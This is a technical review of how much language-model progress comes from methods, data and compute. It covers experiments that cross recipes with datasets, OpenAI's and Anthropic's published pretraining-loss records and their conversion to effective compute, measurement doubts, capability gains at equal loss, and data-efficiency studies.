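Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes a similar comparison using the study's extrapolations for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

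The true dependence on scale may be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies in which it grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

A slowdown could also delay the discovery of new methods. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. That affects whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute.

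But scale-dependence cannot explain every fast estimate. Scaling up a method doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a level it has already reached. In the example, reaching a score of 36 with the new method takes 10^22 FLOP in both year 0 and year 3. Nearly all of the cheapest models from 2023 to 2025 were already Transformers, so the trends based on them, with a median fall of 16× a year, need another explanation.

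A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise argued that the 2024 equation should in principle show no progress if later models trained with equal compute were no better. This check is weaker because the equation does not reliably separate the effects of compute from those of methods.

### The case for data

Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement in software comes from better data, though it is not certain that the figures support this. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, pay experts to write worked solutions, and generate synthetic data (text written by other models). They choose much of this material to teach skills they want the model to have.

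Comparisons between models with similar designs support this view. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, but it performs far better and was trained on more data, which was also much more closely matched to tasks such as mathematics and coding. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. This shows how much developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves them.

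Better data could also explain progress in periods when compute barely grew. In early 2026 Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That would be unexpected if the improvement came from scale-dependent methods, whose benefits grow with compute.

Part of the gain may come from training models on material that resembles the tests. A model trained on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions will do well on tests made of them, while Llama 2 may do better on questions about obscure web forums, which hardly anyone tests. The gain is real for someone who wants mathematics and coding, but it would be a mistake to apply the same figure to everything a model can do.

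For the same reason, data is a poor explanation for the 22,000× figure. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of ordinary text, and training on carefully chosen mathematics problems does little to help a model predict Wikipedia. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss, and trained all their models on the same dataset. Some readers credited data with the part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper makes no such claim and is not meant to explain capability improvements more broadly.

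### Old and new methods crossed with old and new data

In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that compares data and methods directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is a much larger set of web pages, selected with a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

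They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and adjusting the balance between model size and amount of text for each. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The efficiency gain is the compute the older version needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the newer one needed.

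| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, about three times the factor of 3.7 from better recipes. Together they saved far less than the 44× that multiplying these factors would give, much as the ablated components saved less together than their separate effects implied. The researchers found little interaction between recipe and data at one compute budget, where adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. But that figure comes from single training runs and describes scores rather than compute, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

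The choice of benchmarks affects how the datasets rank. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding test might have ranked them differently. Training settings also matter, and the researchers mainly tuned only the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They expect the true uncertainty for the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

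Scale is a more serious limitation, because the experiment's largest runs used a millionth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run. Many changes to model design matter mainly because they keep very large runs from failing, and these changes may save nothing in a small run that would have finished anyway. The experiment therefore probably understates what better methods are worth at the frontier.

It may also overstate the value of filtering. A small model has limited capacity, so removing poor text leaves more room for useful material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) studied training with plentiful compute and scarce data. In its experiments, leaving the data unfiltered hurt performance at low compute, but large models with enough training did best without filtering and even benefited from supposedly poor text. The gain from filtering therefore shrinks with scale,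 unlike the gain from Transformers, which grows.

The September experiment didn't test synthetic data or new material from human experts, which could give different results. Most of its datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and repeated selection from one archive must eventually stop producing gains. Writing new material has no such fixed limit, but there are few public measurements of its benefits per unit of compute.

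Earlier evidence on datasets is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset, but most of the older web datasets they compared were within a factor of three of one another.

### Byrnes's estimate for methods alone

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate allows up to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for several refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× for methods they left out.

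The limit covers only part of what makes models better. Byrnes puts data in a separate category, along with methods for handling long documents and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning. Another category is engineering that makes the same calculation run faster on the same chips. Byrnes expects these gains to hit a ceiling, since a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.

Engineering work can also be double counted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the difficulty of coordinating them lowers that share to 40%. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, they make the system 1.5 times as fast but only return the company to its original efficiency. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year includes some gains of this kind. Over seven years,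 that rate would compound to about 16,000×, although Amodei offered it as a current rate.

Published figures support the idea that much engineering work only maintains efficiency as clusters grow. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, less than a twofold difference. Byrnes had first allowed for a gain of up to 20× from such work, but rewrote that part in response.

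The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use many others. One of these, the Muon optimiser, may by itself improve efficiency about 2×. Gundlach replied that the study set out to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023 and that the later methods are important. The study's results therefore can't support a low estimate for the years since. Byrnes's 2× allowance for everything the study omitted is a guess, and Muon alone could account for all of it.

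### Why nanochat costs 600 times less than GPT-2

Byrnes tests the estimate on nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small chat models. A model trained with it matches GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, which cost about $43,000 in total. Training the nanochat model takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73.

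The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source | Reduction in cost | Lowers the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6× | No |
| Better learning methods | 5× | Yes |
| Faster code and better use of chips | 2.5× | No |
| Better data | 8× | Yes |
| All four | 600× | – |

Only the two factors that lower the number of operations count as software efficiency in the usual sense. Together they give a 40× gain over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Cost can therefore halve every nine months while progress per FLOP is much slower.

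The breakdown shows that Byrnes's view is possible but doesn't confirm it. Only the first factor comes from an independent trend, a 30% yearly increase in computation per dollar. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that multiply to the right total, so 10× from learning methods and 4× from data would fit just as well. Someone could test the split between methods and data by training nanochat on GPT-2's type of data and a GPT-2 design on nanochat's.

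A later experiment shows how faster code can also raise a model's score. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents improved a 12-layer version of nanochat whose training was limited to 90 minutes. The starting recipe scored 0.162 on CORE. Rewriting the attention code, which relates the words in a text to one another, raised the score to 0.170. The agents then used the time this saved to train on more tokens, which raised it to 0.203, and further changes, mainly to the amount of data at each stage, raised it to 0.224. The final recipe is clearly more efficient per hour, but much of that gain came from fitting more training into each hour and would mostly not show up in a measure per FLOP.

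### When data and methods can't be separated

DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher illustrates how hard it is to assign credit without controlled experiments. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher matched two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense using about a tenth of the compute, and took this as an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind also had far better data. Its training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the collection used for the other two families. Since both the data and the developer's methods differed, their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

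The contributions of data and methods are even harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because practice tasks are of little use without a way to learn from them, and the training method needs tasks to work on. Suppose that adding either one alone saves nothing, while adding both reduces the compute needed tenfold. Whichever was added second would seem to deserve all the credit. No experiment could divide the tenfold gain between data and methods, because neither has an effect without the other.

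## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

The experiments that separate the effects of methods from those of data used tiny training runs. Loss figures from the largest runs are rare, but OpenAI published its own in November 2026. Its loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, partly because it fell so little in those earlier years. Converting the recent drop into effective compute requires knowing the floor below which loss cannot fall, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

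### OpenAI's record

Pachocki released the losses of 13 base models on 22 November, judging that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. The series begins with GPT-3.5 and uses the same held-out company code throughout. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists these values:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
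|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. The gain from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage. The losses differ by 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens, so the newer model assigns a typical 100-token passage about e^15, or three million, times the probability that GPT-4 does.

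Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the lowest point, an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR estimates that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

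Two straight lines hide some detail. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it nearly three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a great deal by GPT-6.2. GPT-4.5 is an exception to the flat stretch, because it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. A graph of the lowest loss to date would therefore show a drop in early 2025, a long pause and then another drop.

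The pause partly reflects which base models OpenAI chose to turn into products. The company could still train a better predictor, and had done so with GPT-4.5, but it then probably used less compute to train GPT-5.

Raschka takes the record as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI plotted them only against the date of release or evaluation. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

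### Converting loss into effective compute

The scaling law provides a way to convert a fall in loss into a multiple of effective compute. Subtracting the floor from the loss leaves the reducible loss, which equals A × compute^(−α). Dividing the older model's reducible loss by the newer one's removes A, so

multiple of effective compute = (old reducible loss ÷ new reducible loss)^(1/α)

This is how many times as much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new loss.

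OpenAI has published neither the floor nor α for its code. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 can't apply, because even GPT-3.5 had a much lower loss on this text. Pachocki expects future models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so if that is right, the floor must be below 0.68. Two illustrative values are 0.3 and 0.6. The next table combines them with an α of 0.15, close to the Chinchilla exponents, and assumes that the loss was 0.90 at the break:

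| Change in loss | Multiple if the floor is 0.3 | Multiple if the floor is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) | 6.6× | 82× |
| One year at the earlier pace (0.922 to 0.900) | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| One year at the later pace (0.900 to 0.744) | 7.4× | 133× |

For example, with a floor of 0.3, the reducible loss in the first row falls from 0.61 to 0.46. The ratio is 1.326, and raising it to the power 1 ÷ 0.15 gives a multiple of 6.6. With a floor of 0.6, the same fall of 0.15 nearly halves the reducible loss, from 0.31 to 0.16, and the multiple is 82.

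The exponent is just as uncertain. One can estimate it from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using Karpathy's rule that half a version number meant about ten times as much pretraining compute. If that tenfold increase alone lowered the loss from 0.99 to 0.91, α is about 0.054 with the lower floor and 0.10 with the higher one. The step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model then represents 195× or 760× as much effective compute, instead of 6.6× or 82×. If OpenAI's methods also improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these multiples should be higher still.

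The same fall in loss could therefore reflect anything from a sevenfold to a several-hundredfold gain in effective compute. OpenAI could narrow the range by training models of different sizes with one recipe, measuring their loss on this code and publishing the fitted curve.

### Steady growth and the shape of the curve

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. With the 12× yearly growth from the earlier made-up example, an α of 0.15 and a starting loss of 0.90, the reducible loss shrinks by 31% a year. If the floor is 0.3, the loss falls by 0.19 in the first year, 0.13 in the second and 0.09 in the third. If the floor is 0.6, each fall is half as large.

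Even a straight downward line on the graph therefore implies that effective compute is growing at an increasing rate. If the line gets steeper, that growth rate rises by a larger factor than the slope does. In the table, the loss falls about 7 times as fast after the break, but the logarithm of effective compute rises 8 or 10 times as fast, depending on the floor.

METR's later line can't continue for long. If the loss has a floor of 0.3, effective compute would have to grow 18-fold in the second year to lower the loss by another 0.156, compared with 7.4-fold in the first. If the floor is 0.6, a second fall of that size is impossible, because it would take the loss to 0.588, which is below the floor.

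The same arithmetic can help identify which part of the record is unusual. The next table shows how far a year of 12× growth would lower the loss from 0.90 under each combination of floor and exponent. The last column shows the fall if two years of such growth, 144× in total, reached the models all at once.

| Floor | α | Fall from one year of growth | Fall from two years of growth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
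| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In every row, ordinary growth would have lowered the loss at least three times as fast as the 0.022 a year that METR found for the years before 2026. The later rate of 0.156 a year is below the one-year figure in the first row and roughly twice the other figures. The slow years therefore need explaining under all of these assumptions, and the fast year under only some.

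### A backlog of methods and compute

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for both periods. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When the company solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of improvements together. It also had a compute overhang, meaning computing capacity that had become available but that its pretraining runs had not yet used, so it could enlarge its runs several times in quick succession.

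gw guesses that GPT-6.2, or an internal model built on the same base, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That would put five or six months between Spud and that base model. By outside estimates, a developer's largest training runs take three or four months, so there would have been enough time for another one, or for several that overlapped.

The size of the fall is also plausible. In the last table, releasing two years of ordinary growth at once lowers the loss by 0.12 to 0.32, and a fall from 0.90 to the mathematics model's 0.76 is 0.14. This is only a rough check, because the growth rates are assumed and OpenAI surely put some of its better methods into models before 2026. But it shows that the loss could have fallen this much without research speeding up.

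gw does not claim that this explanation is certainly right, only that it is the null hypothesis other explanations must beat, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog, the fall in loss should slow, whereas a lasting increase in the pace of research would keep it going for longer.

Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence against a purely company-specific explanation, such as a backlog at OpenAI. Kaplan published the curve on 4 December, and METR then added a comparison to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, although less clearly than OpenAI's.

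METR also noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which it said may explain part of the difference between the two breaks. This supports gw's view that the contrast at OpenAI is due in large part to the slow years. The companies used different text, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

### Better methods and help from AI

Better training methods are probably part of any explanation, since gw's backlog includes two years of research. It is unclear whether OpenAI found them at an ordinary pace and applied them late, or began finding them faster. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than more compute. OpenAI's loss figures are compatible with that view, but confirming it would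 require knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

AI assistance could be one reason for faster discovery. Mowshowitz stresses that METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed most of the acceleration there to AI, but the assessment did not cover OpenAI. AI help is also unlikely to have caused the start of the break. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled most of the design of its early 2026 base model in 2025, when AI agents were less capable. AI help is more plausible for the later models, which came after agents had improved.

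Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing when researchers found each improvement, how much compute it saved and how much AI contributed to the work. Research logs and small comparison runs could provide that information, but a graph of loss against release date can't, because improvements found in 2024 and 2026 look the same if OpenAI first used both in the same model.

### Doubts about the measurement

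OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change in tokenizer.

Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss on it averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new model predicts the whole file equally well but its tokenizer divides the file into 900 tokens, its loss per token is 910 ÷ 900, or about 1.01. The new model would appear worse than GPT-4 only because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens.

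This error would make progress between GPT-4 and 2026 look slower than it was. It would not create a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again then. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. One of his concerns is that the measurement uses code, so if OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, newer models would score better without becoming better predictors in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but considers it possible.

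The small amount of text distorts the trend less than it distorts any single loss. Every model predicts the same files, so if those files are unusually easy, all the losses are too low and the differences between them change less. It would be a more serious problem if the files resemble recent training data more than older training data. OpenAI's programmers now use AI to write much of their code, and a model trained on similar AI-written code might predict it easily.

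Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the best available check on Ord's concern about code. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous other text. All the text postdated the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and which kind was used made little difference to the main result.

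This makes it less likely that the use of code explains the whole break, but it doesn't test OpenAI's data. The correlation was weaker for some individual datasets, and OpenAI's record uses only one. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, so they provide little evidence about the flat years. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose that is newer than all of them.

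### Capability gains at equal loss

Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of what has improved. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but GPT-4o has an ECI score of 127 and o3 has 149. The models came out eleven months apart, in May 2024 and April 2025. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models, a 22-point increase would take more than three and a half years.

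If two models have the same loss, the conversion formula gives a multiple of 1, whatever the floor and exponent. A measure of effective compute based on loss would therefore exclude the effect of reinforcement learning and show no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

overfeed.news lists a related statement by OpenAI, that letting a model reason first does not lower its perplexity. Reasoning can help a model find a bug by testing several ideas before answering. It does not help much to guess which variable name a particular programmer typed next. Loss depends on many predictions of the second kind, while most benchmarks reward the first.

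Kaplan raises the same objection for Anthropic's models. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as shown by the ECI and other measures, while loss barely changed. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan mainly objects to using loss to set limits on development, because it misses much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica's summary of the post, a limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

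Developers might also game any measure that carries consequences. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss becomes infinite when one appears in the text, even though it could be just as capable otherwise. A developer that wanted to appear less advanced could look for subtler ways to raise its loss without weakening its product. OpenAI had no such incentive when it trained the models in its historical record.

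Ivanov also estimated how much capability rises while loss stays the same. For the 19 open-weight models, Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

With b and c fitted to the data, the equation explained 90% of the variation in the scores. At a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%) came without any improvement in loss.

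The 6.9 points include everything other than loss that improved over time, such as better reinforcement learning and more reasoning per answer, and the equation can't separate these causes. Results from other companies' models could also differ, and Ivanov is unsure whether the ratio holds for closed frontier models. Nearly the entire gain from GPT-4o to o3 came at equal loss. The share of gains that came at equal loss was presumably much smaller after early 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling fast.

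### Breaks at different times

The timing of the trend breaks is harder to explain than the gap between two models. According to Epoch AI, capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Nostalgebraist traces that acceleration to OpenAI, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. When its loss began to fall steeply in 2026, the ECI and METR's capability index showed no matching break.

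Anthropic's lead can't fully explain this. Its models set the highest ECI scores in mid-2026, so a speed-up at OpenAI might not have affected the frontier. But OpenAI's own best score rose by 14.2 points in the year to July 2026, compared with 18.7 the year before. The year to July 2026 includes only about five months after the break in loss and none of the GPT-6 models, so an acceleration might have come later.

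In a note dated 5 December 2026, "Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies", METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that benchmark results depend on two abilities that can improve separately, according to Techkoll. These are how well the base model predicts, which loss measures, and how effectively the model uses additional output tokens, for example to try several approaches or check its work. Both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either ability can raise a score.

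Suppose OpenAI's score on an index rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better predictions contribute 2 of those points and better use of tokens contributes 12. In 2026, they contribute 9 and 5. The loss would then fall much faster in 2026, even though the total gain was the same. These numbers are made up, but the note suggests that the balance between the two abilities has shifted across OpenAI's models.

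A weakness of this account is that gains from using tokens would have to slow at about the time that gains from better predictions sped up, and by a similar amount. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from post-training back to pretraining, which would fit gw's description of the company's earlier trouble with pretraining. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its research reports.

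Alternatively, the indices may be too imprecise at the top to reveal a change within a few months, or a lower loss on OpenAI's code may bring smaller gains on other tasks. One could test METR's idea by limiting all the models to the same small number of output tokens. If the idea is right, progress under that limit should have been slow before 2026 and much faster afterwards, even though the unrestricted scores rose steadily.

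## Progress per training token and per parameter

In small experiments, researchers have cut the amount of text needed to reach a given loss by factors of 1.3 to 10, mostly by using far more compute per token. Per parameter, models have improved very quickly on reasoning tests but hardly at all at recalling obscure facts.

### Saving data by spending compute

Data efficiency compares how many training tokens different methods need to reach the same capability. If a method reaches some loss or score with D tokens and a baseline needs D′ tokens to match it, the method is D′ ÷ D times as data-efficient. Only distinct tokens count, so training twice on the same text doubles the compute but not the data.

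A method can raise data efficiency while lowering compute efficiency. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage and also on a copy with some tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised details. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, this helped about as much as having 30% more text. But the second copy roughly doubles the compute per step. Ordinary training on 30% more text would need only about 30% more compute, so the method makes sense only for a developer that has run short of text.

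### Experiments with a fixed supply of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model one could make from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. The usual approach is to enlarge the model and train on the same text several times. Beyond a certain point this made the models worse, because they began to memorise the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

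Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, solved this problem, and the loss kept falling as the models grew. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, stronger weight decay would lower the loss from 3.75 to 3.43, and adding ensembling would lower it to 3.17.

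The best ensemble they actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their rule for ensembles implies, training the ensemble took 80 times as much compute as training one of the models for a single pass. The final model can be smaller, though. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

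Later experiments used the compute in other ways. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times. Joining the rewrites into one long document worked better than shuffling them, and inserting generated explanations between parts of the original worked better still. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

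| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Use of the extra compute | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million | Partly hidden copies | 1.3× |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million | Separate rewrites | 1.48× |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million | Rewrites joined together | 1.64× |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million | Inserted explanations | 1.80× |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | One large model, strong weight decay | 2.09× |
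| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | Ensemble of five | 3.75× |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | Unlimited ensembles, extrapolated | 5.17× |
| Q Labs | 100 million | Ensemble of ten | 10× |

The multiples can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ. The first four rows start from models that already had strong weight decay, so their gains come on top of the improvement from weight decay. The rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the count of distinct tokens leaves out the text Meta trained that model on, which was far more than 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that copying from a stronger model doesn't explain the whole gain, but they didn't train a generator on the same limited text to check.

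An even larger multiple, 17.5×, comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single model trained on the full 73 billion. Part of that gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline. Smaller batches alone raised the average score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and Kim and colleagues did not make the same change to the 73-billion-token run.

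Each of these multiples compares two recipes rather than two dates, so none is a yearly rate. The 2024 scaling equation that includes the date implies that effective data grew about 2.5× a year, but its split of progress between data and parameters was unreliable.

### How often the same text can be reused

The simplest way to spend compute on a fixed text is to repeat it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe an earlier law in which each extra pass is worth less than the one before, so that no number of passes can push the value of the text above a ceiling. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, use the same form:

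value in fresh copies of the text = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

Here r is the number of extra passes and R is the most they can ever add. R is constant in the earlier law, but Qin and colleagues found that it falls as the ratio of tokens to parameters rises and, at a fixed ratio, as the model grows. Their fitted constants give an R of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter. Four passes over the text are then equivalent to one pass over 3.1 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes to only 4.9 times as much. The next table gives the ceiling for other model sizes at the same ratio.

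| Parameters | Most that repetition can make the text worth |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 20 copies |
| 600 million | 5.0 copies |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.5 copies |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 1.6 copies |

Qin and colleagues call training compute-bound while more passes over the data still lower the loss, data-bound when only new text would lower it, and model-bound when only a larger model would. If the extrapolation is right, a large model becomes data-bound after very few passes.

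Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a stricter limit. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text, but with 500 million distinct tokens and one fixed recipe, the predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. That takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and using more compute for a larger model or more passes raised the predicted loss. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass, which the formula above doesn't allow.

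The two groups disagree about how the value of repeating text depends on model size and on the amount of text. With the text held fixed, Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate fewer passes, with the best number falling from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. In Qin and colleagues' fit, the ceiling for a fixed text hardly changes with model size. For a model of a given size, having more text makes repetition less valuable in Qin and colleagues' fit but more valuable in Chai and Xiong's measurements. Chai and Xiong's result is more direct, because they compared repeated runs with measured runs on fresh text. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted curve, which magnifies small errors in the loss.

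Both limits could change with a different training recipe. Chai and Xiong kept their recipe fixed, and the 2025 experiments had already shown that stronger weight decay lets larger models keep improving where the standard recipe fails.

### If the supply of text stops growing

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows 4× a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, that growth in compute requires the amount of training text to double each year. If the supply of text stayed constant, a one-off 1.8× gain in data efficiency would make up for the shortfall for about ten months. A 5.17× gain would do so for 2.4 years, and a 10× gain for 3.3 years. After that, developers would need further improvements in data efficiency or new sources of data, such as material written by experts.

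The loss would also improve only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' fit, the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to a power of about 0.235. Using data 5.17 times as efficiently would therefore shrink that part by about a third.

It is unclear whether such gains would carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found curves of nearly the same shape for the old and new recipes, which implies that the gain is a constant multiple at any scale. But a run on 10 trillion tokens would use over 6,000 times as much text, and Qin and colleagues' falling ceiling suggests that the benefit of repetition would mostly disappear at that scale. They also predict that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, but they used a small model to paraphrase, and in the 2026 experiments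 more capable models gained more from rewritten documents.

If text became scarce, developers would adopt methods that use much more compute so that models learn a little more from each token. Capability per token would rise while capability per FLOP fell. An analyst who tracked only compute could mistake a successful response to scarce data for a decline in the quality of methods.

### Capability density

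Researchers also measure progress per parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same score. To estimate it, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of up to about 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to test questions. They used larger open-weight models to relate loss to scores, then worked backwards from a model's score to its effective size.

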